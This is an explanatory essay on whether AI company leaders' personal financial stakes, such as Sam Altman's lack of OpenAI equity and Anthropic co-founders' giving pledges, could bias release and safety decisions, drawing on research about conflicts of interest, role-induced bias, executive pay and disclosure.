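# Do AI lab leaders' personal financial arrangements constrain safety decisions?

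## How a leader's money could affect a safety decision

Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, holds no direct equity in the company, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had shares worth about $20 billion at the price of its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. All seven say they will give away 80% of their equity.

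Equity is ownership of part of a company, as shares or rights to shares, so its worth rises and falls with the company's value. Altman's choice to hold no equity is an equity waiver. The co-founders' promise is a giving pledge, a stated intention to donate, which may or may not be legally binding. Both matter to people outside the companies because a few leaders have great influence over safety decisions, meaning choices that trade speed or revenue against risk. Examples include pausing a model's training, delaying a release, and changing the policy on when a release has to wait. If caution lowers the company's value, a leader with a large stake personally loses money, and might be less cautious than the rest of the world would like.

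OpenAI had planned to list on the stock market in late 2026, but Altman said the company delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That is the chief executive's own explanation, and companies delay listings for many reasons, but a delay for that reason would be an example of weighing safety against money.

### From stake to conduct

A leader's money changes what a company does only if the leader has a financial stake in the decision, that stake influences the leader's judgement, the leader has power over the decision, and the company carries the decision out.

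A leader's stake is their economic exposure, meaning how much they gain or lose when the company's value changes. It includes options and holdings through a fund, as well as shares in the leader's own name. Altman has what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" of exposure to OpenAI through an old investment in Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Dina reported. A stake cannot affect a safety decision if the exposure is zero or too small to sway anyone, though it is hard to say how small that is.

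When ethicists and lawyers speak of a conflict of interest, they are worried about the effect on judgement. A careful definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences the person's judgement. *Principles* also cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people may not notice the influence. A leader's sincere statement that money doesn't affect their decisions is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

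A leader's financial stake doesn't affect a decision if the leader would decide the same way without it, but outsiders can rarely establish whether that is the case. The committee argued that nobody can reliably infer motives from a record of many small judgements, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. Whether an AI model is ready for release must often be a close call too. Conflict-of-interest policies therefore address a person's circumstances without trying to judge their character.

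Interests other than money can also distort judgement. The National Academies committee included professional advancement and recognition among them, and said policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly, not because it necessarily corrupts more. Waiving equity does not address a leader's interest in power. According to Dina, when an interviewer asked Altman whether he does his job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true".

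A rich shareholder with no say in a decision cannot turn a private interest into company policy. Power over the decision comes partly from the job and partly from voting power, the share of shareholder votes a person controls. Voting power can differ greatly from financial stake. Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, put each co-founder's economic stake at about 1.3%, or roughly 9% for all seven, while a single special share gives the group 50.1% of the votes.

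But power also lets a leader choose caution when investors would prefer profit. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Taking power from a leader with a financial stake is an improvement only if whoever receives that power has less money at stake or better judgement.

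Whether a leader's decision is carried out depends on other people. A board can overrule a chief executive, and engineers can refuse or leave. They can stop a leader whose stake has made them reckless, but also one with no stake who wants to wait. These other people have money in the company too. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. At Anthropic, employees with stock options had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, according to a company filing cited in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*. Their stakes could influence their own decisions in a similar way, though they usually have much less power than a chief executive.

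### What a delay costs the person who orders it

A person who owns a fraction of a company gains or loses that fraction of any change in the company's value. For example, a hypothetical leader owns 2% of a company worth $500 billion, a holding of $10 billion. If delaying a release lowers the company's value by 5%, or $25 billion, the leader loses 2% of that, or $500 million.

Anthropic's shares rose from the offer price of $83 to $97.17 on their first day of trading, Sloan reported. Each co-founder kept roughly 240 million shares after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and so gained about $3.4 billion on paper by the close.

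Economists have long measured executives' incentives in much this way. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, stockholding and the risk of dismissal. That is an s of about 0.3%. The equivalent figure is $20 for the invented leader and $13 for an Anthropic co-founder, whose s is 1.3%.

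Many readers took Jensen and Murphy's small number to mean that performance hardly affected executives' wealth. A later paper, *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, disputed that reading. It used 15 years of data on the largest American firms, counted changes in the value of executives' stock and options, and found a very strong relation between performance and pay. The two results can be reconciled because, in a very large company, a small s multiplies a very large ΔV. Even at $3.25 per $1,000, the $25 billion delay would cost its chief executive about $81 million.

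A large owner has a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster, because it would destroy the company's value. But ΔV includes only the harm that the company itself bears, and a shareholder cannot lose more than the shares are worth.

Suppose that releasing on time carries a 1% chance of an accident, and that the delay would remove that risk. The accident would wipe out the company's $500 billion value and do $10 trillion of damage to other people, far more than the company could pay. These figures are also invented.

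- For the leader, waiting costs $500 million for certain. It avoids a 1% chance of losing the $10 billion holding, which is worth $100 million on average. Waiting leaves the leader $400 million worse off.
- For everyone together, waiting costs $25 billion. It avoids an average loss of $5 billion to the company and $100 billion to others. Waiting leaves the world $80 billion better off.

Reducing the leader's stake, s, weakens the financial incentive to release but does not reverse it. If the leader gave away 80% of the holding, s would fall to 0.4%. Waiting would then cost the leader $100 million, and avoiding the accident would be worth $20 million to them. The incentive to release would be a fifth as strong. It would disappear only at s = 0, when the leader would also lose the stake's financial incentive to avoid the accident. Conscience, reputation, ambition and the leader's other assets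 could still influence the decision.

This arithmetic doesn't measure the size of the bias. A loss of $500 million leaves the invented leader with $9.5 billion, and it's unclear whether anyone that rich would bend a judgement to avoid it. The National Academies committee thought it reasonable to assume that a bigger gain is more likely to have influence, and advised measuring a gain against the typical income of the profession concerned, but neither rule was made for billionaires.

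### Five ways to limit the influence

A leader who takes no shares in the company avoids the main financial exposure, but the job, its authority and anything the leader owns outside the company could still influence a safety decision.

A leader who pledges to donate shares still owns them until the gift happens, so the pledge changes only the plan for the money. That plan may well affect the leader's judgement. The National Academies committee was less concerned about payments that support an institution's work than about payments that raise an individual's own income, and the same reasoning favours a founder who expects to keep a fifth of the money over one who expects to keep all of it. But a leader who hopes to fund a great deal of good work with the shares still has a reason to want a high share price, and may find that reason easier to be proud of than personal gain.

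An irrevocable transfer ends the donor's ownership of the shares. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited in an Associated Press report on KSL. The couple did not disclose which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check the terms. A more common vehicle is the donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which donors give assets permanently while still advising where the money goes.

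Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. The person keeps their financial stake but gives up power over that one decision. Altman owns stakes worth over $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, and he testified in court that he recused himself on both sides of a 2024 deal with one of them, the fusion-energy company Helion, according to Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*. Recusal works for a contract with a particular supplier, but it hardly works for deciding whether to release the company's main product, because that decision is part of the chief executive's job.

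The remaining option is to give authority over the company to directors or trustees who have no financial stake in its success. This leaves the leaders' own financial exposure unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one example. According to Financial Express, it holds one special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The National Academies committee said that the reviewers in any such review must be effective, independent and free of conflicts of their own.

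### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The table shows whether each arrangement removes the leader's financial exposure, whether the leader can undo it, whether the leader also gives up control, and who can enforce it. It describes each arrangement in its basic form, without any added contract terms.

| Arrangement | Removes the exposure? | Can the leader undo it? | Gives up control? | Who can enforce it? |
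| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking no shares | Yes, except indirect holdings | Yes, if the board agrees to grant shares later | The votes, but not the job | Nobody |
| Pledging to donate | Not until the gift happens | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Irrevocable transfer | Yes, for the shares that move | No | Only if the votes move too | The recipient, as owner |
| Recusal | No | Yes, at the next decision | For one decision | The board |
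| Disinterested overseers | No | Depends on who can change the company's rules | Yes, within the overseers' remit | The overseers, and courts |

The question about control is the easiest to overlook, because people may assume that giving away shares also means giving away the votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has irrevocable proxies to vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, Financial Express reported. Those shares were worth about $384 million at the offer price. He still votes the shares although he gains nothing personally if they rise, so the arrangement addresses concerns about greed but not about concentrated power.

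Enforcing a commitment requires someone who has the legal right to object and wants to use it. According to Sloan, Anthropic's prospectus describes the co-founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a charity counting on the money would have no claim if a founder changed their mind. Overseers have a stronger position, but only while nobody can overrule them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees, who hold a great deal of stock, side with them.

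## Evidence on whether a financial stake biases judgement

Limiting what a leader can gain helps only if the money would otherwise affect their judgement. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who take one side of a dispute come to believe that side's case, often within an hour and without noticing how far their view has moved. It is less clear that money, rather than simply being on a side, causes this. Studies of executives suggest that stock options encourage risk-taking, but they mostly measure risk to shareholders. None of the studies below looked at the head of an AI company.

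### Learning your side before reading the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Autor describes the design in a 2006 MIT lecture, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. They had 30 minutes to agree on what the defendant should pay. They were dividing $10 of real money, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the case. If they failed to agree, the award that a judge had actually set, $30,560, applied, and both lost money to legal fees. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, so an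 honest guess paid best.

The experimenters told some people which side they would argue before they read the testimony, and told others only after they had read it and guessed the award. Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who found out later. Everyone had the same money at stake when they negotiated, so the difference probably came from how they had read the testimony. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their own and their coauthors' experiments, concluded that the bias results from selective evaluation of information. Someone who reads the testimony as the plaintiff gives more weight to the plaintiff's arguments and then makes an honest but biased estimate.

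If the bias works this way, sincerity does not protect a leader from it, and the timing of giving up a stake matters. Someone who has spent months reading a model's test results as a large shareholder may not become neutral by selling the shares the week before the release decision. The point about timing goes beyond the experiment, in which nobody gave up a stake, and it applies only to evidence the leader has already absorbed. A leader who sold last year is in a better position to judge a new model's results today.

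The size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role before reading. But the effect was much smaller than the original, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, favoured the explanation that there was no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. Among their participants, self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained the whole drop in settlements, which fits the original account.

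Experiments that measure beliefs directly provide better evidence that people take on their side's view. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument, with one student as counsel for the government, one as counsel for the defendant and one as the judge. Afterwards they anonymously predicted who would win the real case. More than 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The judges fell in between.

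These students were assigned their roles at random and had no financial stake in the outcome, and most had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In the one semester when students got their roles five days in advance, the gap was, if anything, smaller, though the comparison is loose because those students also received longer reading materials. Spamann also cites evidence that the bias continues after people leave the role, when they no longer have any motive to distort their view. Instructions to be impartial don't seem to prevent it. In an experiment described in Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), people investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side they had drawn.

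### Auditors, agents and the effect of pay

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 working auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, who are closer to chief executives than law students are. The auditors read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 100. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

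This result is modest, but it is worth taking seriously because it appeared even though the role was imaginary and none of the auditors stood to gain from approving anything. They were also on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Of the laboratory results here, this one probably carries over best to decisions to release an AI model, which are often close calls of the same kind.

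Moore and colleagues then tested money separately from the role, this time with 112 members of the public. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of an invented company and an agent advising each. After giving their advice, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Although every agent now had a reason to be accurate and nobody to please, sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

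The experimenters paid some agents a flat $9. Others got $3 plus a payment that rose or fell with the price their client negotiated, and the rest got $3 plus whatever future business, worth up to $10, the client chose to give them. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private valuations. Agents on the flat fee still took their client's side, though they had nothing to gain from it. In a further experiment every agent got the flat $9, and the gap in valuations appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

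This finding suggests that an equity waiver may not make a leader impartial. A chief executive without shares still routinely makes the company's case to investors, customers, recruits and governments, and if advocacy is enough to bias judgement, the waiver does not remove that bias.

But the experiment can't show that large sums don't matter. It varied pay by only a few dollars, and its 56 agents were split across three pay schemes and two sides, with about nine in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation, that money gives people an obvious reason for having argued a case, so they don't need to persuade themselves that they believed it. If so, a leader who has turned down the money might end up more convinced by their own arguments than one who admits to wanting it. That is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat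 a waiver as proof of clear judgement.

Larger experiments do find that money biases advice. According to RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues ran experiments on more than 2,000 people and concluded that self-deception helps advisers favour themselves while still thinking of themselves as ethical. Advisers who learned of their commission before assessing the products gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. The motorcycle case showed the same order effect, except that people learned their side rather than their commission. Money and role therefore both seem likely to contribute to bias, but nobody has measured how much each contributes for someone with billions of dollars at stake.

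### Why people fail to correct for it

The agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. In the experiment that varied pay, sellers' agents thought the role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million, or an eighth, of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' valuations. In the later experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. Leaders who know they have a conflict of interest and try to allow for it may well correct for only a small part of its effect.

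Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest affects judgement automatically and mostly outside awareness, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. Tired or busy people have less capacity for such thought, so self-interest tends to have more influence on them. The theory would apply to a laboratory that makes release decisions in a hurry. But it relies partly on experiments about unconscious goals, and many well-known findings in that branch of psychology later failed to replicate. The measured biases above are therefore better evidence than this explanation of them.

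Their account of how misconduct develops doesn't depend on that research. They think few professionals set out to enrich themselves at others' expense. People make small decisions where the principle is unclear, get used to pushing the boundary, and then have to carry on, because stopping would mean admitting that their earlier decisions were wrong. An AI company's leader who has approved several releases based on a weak safety test has a reason to keep believing the test is adequate, whether or not they own shares.

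Legal penalties may not help much either. Moore and colleagues point out that an auditor knows the client personally, while the investors who rely on the audit are strangers, and that punishment is distant and uncertain. They expect immediate, vivid incentives to influence judgement more than remote ones, even when the remote ones are severe. For a chief executive, a rival's launch next week is more vivid than a catastrophe that might someday harm strangers.

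Telling people about the bias doesn't remove it. Spamann reminded some of his students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that negotiators warned about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

A different instruction worked much better. Using the same motorcycle case with 98 MBA students in 49 pairs, Babcock and colleagues asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Only one of those pairs (4%) failed to settle, against nine of the rest (35%). The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guess at the judge's award averaged about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,800 in the others. The sample was small, and some students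 may have guessed the purpose of the exercise, but the effect is large for such a simple procedure. A board could copy it by requiring the chief executive to write out the best case for delay before each major release. This would address bias from the leader's role as well as from their shares, whereas an equity waiver addresses only the shares.

Applying these findings to AI companies takes judgement, because the participants were mostly young and inexperienced and played for a few dollars or for course marks. Experience doesn't obviously remove the bias, since the auditors had worked for five years on average and neither their age nor their experience changed the results. Babcock and Loewenstein also found a self-serving view of fairness in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, although Autor lists other possible explanations, including that negotiators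 say self-serving things as a tactic. It would be surprising if AI executives were an exception. None of these experiments can show whether the bias is large enough to change a decision to release or pause.

### What executives do with shares and options

In research on executives, by contrast, the stakes are real and large, but companies don't set chief executives' pay at random. Companies that want risk-taking hire bold people and pay them in options, so a link between options and risk-taking might reflect the hiring rather than the pay.

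Shares and options give different incentives. A share loses value when the price falls. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and if the market price ends up lower, the holder doesn't use it. In the invented example below, two executives at a company whose shares trade at $100 are considering a gamble with an even chance of moving the price to $140 or to $50. One has 1,000 shares, and the other has 1,000 options to buy at $100.

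| Outcome | Share price | Value of 1,000 shares | Value of 1,000 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gamble | $100 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Gamble succeeds | $140 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Gamble fails | $50 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Average if they gamble | $95 | $95,000 | $20,000 |

The gamble is bad for the company, but it earns the executive with options $20,000 on average, while costing the executive with shares $5,000. This difference shrinks once the share price is far above the option's exercise price, because the option holder then has a lot to lose. Anthropic's co-founders hold shares, and its employees' options already show large paper gains, so both groups' incentives are now closer to a shareholder's than to those of the option holder in the table.

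*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) comes closest to measuring safety, using product recalls at companies whose products the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies that gave a larger share of the chief executive's pay in stock options later had more recalls. The relationship was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job a long time.

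That exception matters here, because founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness. A recall shows that a product was faulty, but also that the company or the regulator found the fault and acted on it, so a careful company could have more recalls than a careless one. The finding is also a correlation, and it comes from companies that make food, drugs and medical devices under a regulator with decades of practice. It is only suggestive evidence that options make leaders less careful about harm to customers.

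*Managerial Risk-Taking Behavior and Equity-Based Compensation* (Low, 2009) provides better evidence on cause. In the mid-1990s, changes in Delaware law made companies incorporated there harder to take over. Executives had less reason to fear losing their jobs and were freer to avoid risk. On average, they cut their companies' risk by 6%. The cuts came mainly at companies whose chief executives had weak equity incentives, especially those whose own wealth rose little when the share price became more volatile. Executives whose wealth rose more with volatility mostly kept risk at the same level.

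Since the executives didn't choose the change in the law, this is fairly good evidence that equity pay affects how much risk a company takes. But risk here means swings in the share price. Low found that the cautious executives destroyed value for their shareholders, so from an investor's point of view, equity pay that encouraged risk was working as intended. An AI company that skips a safety test is taking a risk with other people's lives or property, which the study doesn't measure. The study does support the narrower claim that leaders with little equity are more willing to play safe when they are free to. For someone worried about reckless releases, that counts in favour of equity waivers.

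### Bank chiefs who lost their own money

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that American banks whose chief executives' holdings before the 2008 crisis gave them interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and by some measures did worse. The chief executives didn't sell their shares ahead of the crash, and they lost a great deal of money in it. This is evidence against a common defence of large shareholdings, that owners won't risk a disaster that would ruin them too.

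The simplest reading is that the bank CEOs didn't foresee the crisis because they believed the loans were sound, as the experiments would predict of people who had spent years with a stake in that belief. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that banks that paid their CEOs more in options did worse. Their results therefore count against the simple claim that options encourage harmful risk-taking, as well as the claim that ownership encourages prudence.

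Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, dispute that the bankers were net losers. They found that from 2000 to 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. Executives who have already taken out that much can afford to lose the rest. This finding is compatible with the other paper, which measures losses in the crash rather than cash taken out over nine years.

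Banks resemble AI companies in that outsiders bear much of the damage when things go wrong. But bankers had decades of data on loan defaults, while AI companies have no such record of catastrophic failures to learn from. If bank chiefs with large personal stakes misjudged a risk they had data on, a large stake is unlikely to make an AI company's founder a good judge of a risk without precedent. The argument that founders will be careful because they have so much to lose therefore deserves little weight.

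### Leaders who give up pay

*The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary*, a working paper by Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, examines chief executives who take a salary of one dollar, an apparent precedent for an AI leader who gives up money. These executives made up for the lost salary with equity pay, which attracts less attention. They tended to be richer, more influential and more overconfident than other chief executives. The researchers interpret the one-dollar salary as opportunism.

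Overconfidence is hard to measure from outside, and a rich founder may have better reasons for taking no salary, such as keeping cash in a struggling company. But the finding about equity matters whatever the motive, because a leader who swaps salary for shares ties more of their income to the company's value. Waiving equity does the reverse, so the one-dollar salary is a poor guide to how a leader without shares would behave. It is more useful as a reason for outsiders to check everything else the leader owns.

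A leader who makes a visible sacrifice might also feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) found that people who had just had a chance to show they were unprejudiced were more willing to voice a preference that might look prejudiced. Similarly, a founder who has promised away a fortune might think "I'm obviously not doing this for the money" and examine their own decisions less closely.

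The research behind that worry is shaky, so moral licensing is a weak reason to object to a giving pledge or an equity waiver. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. When Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, tried to correct for missing studies, the effect fell to about 0.18 or vanished, depending on the method.

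### Whether disclosure helps

The usual alternative to removing a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in an experiment. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had a better look. When advisers were paid more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they were paid more for high guesses and the guesser didn't know it, they suggested about $20. When the guesser did know, they suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it.

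Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned. This second explanation is a form of moral licensing, so the doubts about moral licensing also apply to it.

Unlike people advised about a jar of coins, the people affected by a release decision often receive no advice that they could discount. Investors can read in Anthropic's prospectus what the founders own, and pay less for the shares if that worries them. Someone harmed by an unsafe model can't do anything comparable, so disclosure by AI leaders could protect such people only by changing what the leaders do.

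Disclosure can reduce bias when people are able to avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Advisers turned it down more often when they would have to disclose the conflict. They also did so when disclosure was voluntary, because they liked being able to declare that they had no conflict. A leader who has not yet received any shares is in much the same position and can decline them, but a founder who already owns shares would have to sell them or give them away to avoid the conflict.

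## Holding no equity: Sam Altman at OpenAI

Altman held no equity at first because OpenAI had none to give. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners, and it attracted researchers with salaries. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the organisation's tax filings, lists pay of $1.9 million in 2016 for Ilya Sutskever, the research director, and none for Altman until 2019.

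That year OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, and Altman became chief executive. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The for-profit arm could also reward employees with equity, but Altman chose not to take any. His co-founder Greg Brockman had urged him to, and said in November 2026 that it was one of the few things they disagreed about, according to NDTV Profit.

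### What OpenAI pays him

| Year | Pay | Other compensation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 to 2018 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

The pay and other compensation in the table come from the filings that ProPublica collects, and the totals are sums of the two. News reports put Altman's salary at either $66,000 or about $76,000, and both figures come from these filings. The $76,001 that Fortune (2024) reported is his total for 2023. The $66,000 in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) is his 2024 pay without other compensation, which usually covers benefits such as health insurance. His total for 2024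 was about $114,000.

These sums are too small to matter to a man with billions of dollars. Jensen and Murphy counted the risk of dismissal among a chief executive's financial incentives, but if Altman were dismissed, he would hardly notice the lost salary.

The better evidence that Altman has no equity is his statement to Congress, where knowingly lying is a crime. OpenAI's tax filings don't prove it, because the amounts they list leave out equity pay, as Fortune pointed out. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 discloses that three of the 12 people it lists took part in an equity scheme, but it doesn't say which three. They are probably Brockman, Sutskever and the treasurer, Chris Clark, the only people for whom it gives a detailed pay breakdown.

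### How the waiver has held

Altman made that statement on 16 May 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI oversight. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him on how much he earned, Altman said he made enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. According to Fox News, he added, "I'm doing this because I love it."

A month later, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that he already had "enough money", but added, "I still get a lot of selfish benefit from this" (Robison, 2023). So he was already giving personal reasons for running OpenAI in 2023, though he didn't present them as a conflict of interest.

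Altman's waiver of equity nearly ended in 2024, if press reports were right. According to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page about OpenAI's ownership, Bloomberg reported that September that the company was discussing a 7% stake for him, then worth about $10.5 billion. The page also quotes the board's reply that "no specific figures have been discussed", which does not rule out that the board had discussed a stake of unspecified size. In November, Fortune still reported, citing Bloomberg, that the company had discussed giving him a stake as part of a possible change to a for-profit structure.

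OpenAI made a version of that change in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The reorganisation was an obvious time to grant Altman equity, but *Leaked Cap Table* says he received none. The page is anonymous, which makes it a weak source, but everything Altman has said since agrees with it.

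In April 2026 a table of OpenAI's supposed shareholders spread online after the investor Sheel Mohnot shared it on X, according to Parameter. The VC Corner (2026) gives Altman's entry as "None/Pending", while *Leaked Cap Table* gives it as "TBD/Pending". Some readers took this as a sign that an equity grant was coming, and people could bet on one at Kalshi, a prediction market. But the table was labeled as estimated and unofficial. "Pending" may be only a guess by whoever compiled it, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's board intended.

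By the autumn Altman was calling the waiver a mistake. In the Vanity Fair interview that Dina reported, published on 5 October, he described having no equity as a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think that way. He said money used to motivate him a great deal, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. He said that doing the job for power "would be closer to true", and added that he did it because it was the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark.

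He repeated the regret twice in November. Infobae reported that he told the podcaster Raj Shamani he had gone without equity for what seemed like good reasons, but that it had confused people. On 18 November, on stage with Brockman at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said, "I should have listened to Greg." In the following weeks, there was no public sign that OpenAI had granted him a stake or proposed one.

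### The indirect stake

Altman has an indirect holding in OpenAI through his old Y Combinator investment. In such holdings, a person usually owns part of a fund that owns part of a company, so the person's exposure is the product of the two fractions. For example, someone who owned 1% of a fund that owned 0.5% of a company would have an exposure of 0.005%. Such a person normally has no say in how the fund votes or when it sells.

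Altman's exposure may well be as tiny in percentage terms as he says. But OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, and 0.005% of that is $62.5 million. HotNews.ro also reports that Forbes estimates his wealth at $3.1 billion, so $62.5 million would be about 2% of what he owns. If the true figure is anywhere near that, it seems unlikely to sway a decision about a release. Altman hasn't published the amount, though he could easily settle the matter by doing so.

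### The case for holding none

The main argument for the waiver is that it removes nearly all of Altman's direct financial gain from a rushed release. If he held the full 7% stake reported in 2024, and a delay cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by 5%, he would lose about $4.4 billion, more than his estimated fortune. Without the stake, he would lose almost nothing directly.

Low's study of executives gives this argument some support, but experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that running OpenAI would bias Altman's judgement even if he held no shares.

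People also defend the waiver as a credible signal of Altman's motives because it would be too expensive to fake. A person who mainly wanted money would hardly turn down a stake that could be worth tens of billions of dollars, so the refusal is evidence that Altman mainly wants something else.

The strength of this evidence depends on what Altman thought he was giving up. In 2019 nobody knew OpenAI would be worth more than a trillion dollars. The equity some of its officers hold consists of profits interests, which are rights to a share of growth in the company's value after the grant date. They would pay nothing if the company closed on the day of the grant. Assuming Altman would have received something similar, he turned down a chance of future wealth when he was already rich and the chance may have looked small. His original choice is therefore weaker evidence about him than it appears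 to be at today's valuation.

Going without equity since then is more impressive, because he has known for years how valuable a stake would be. But outsiders can't tell how much of that was his choice, since he may have turned down offers or the board may never have made any.

Even strong evidence that a leader isn't motivated by money leaves open what the leader wants instead. Someone might refuse shares out of a wish to protect the world from dangerous AI or to be the person who builds it, and these motives could lead to very different decisions about when to release a model. Altman's own answers suggest that he is motivated by interest, influence and a place in history, which are compatible with caution but don't require it.

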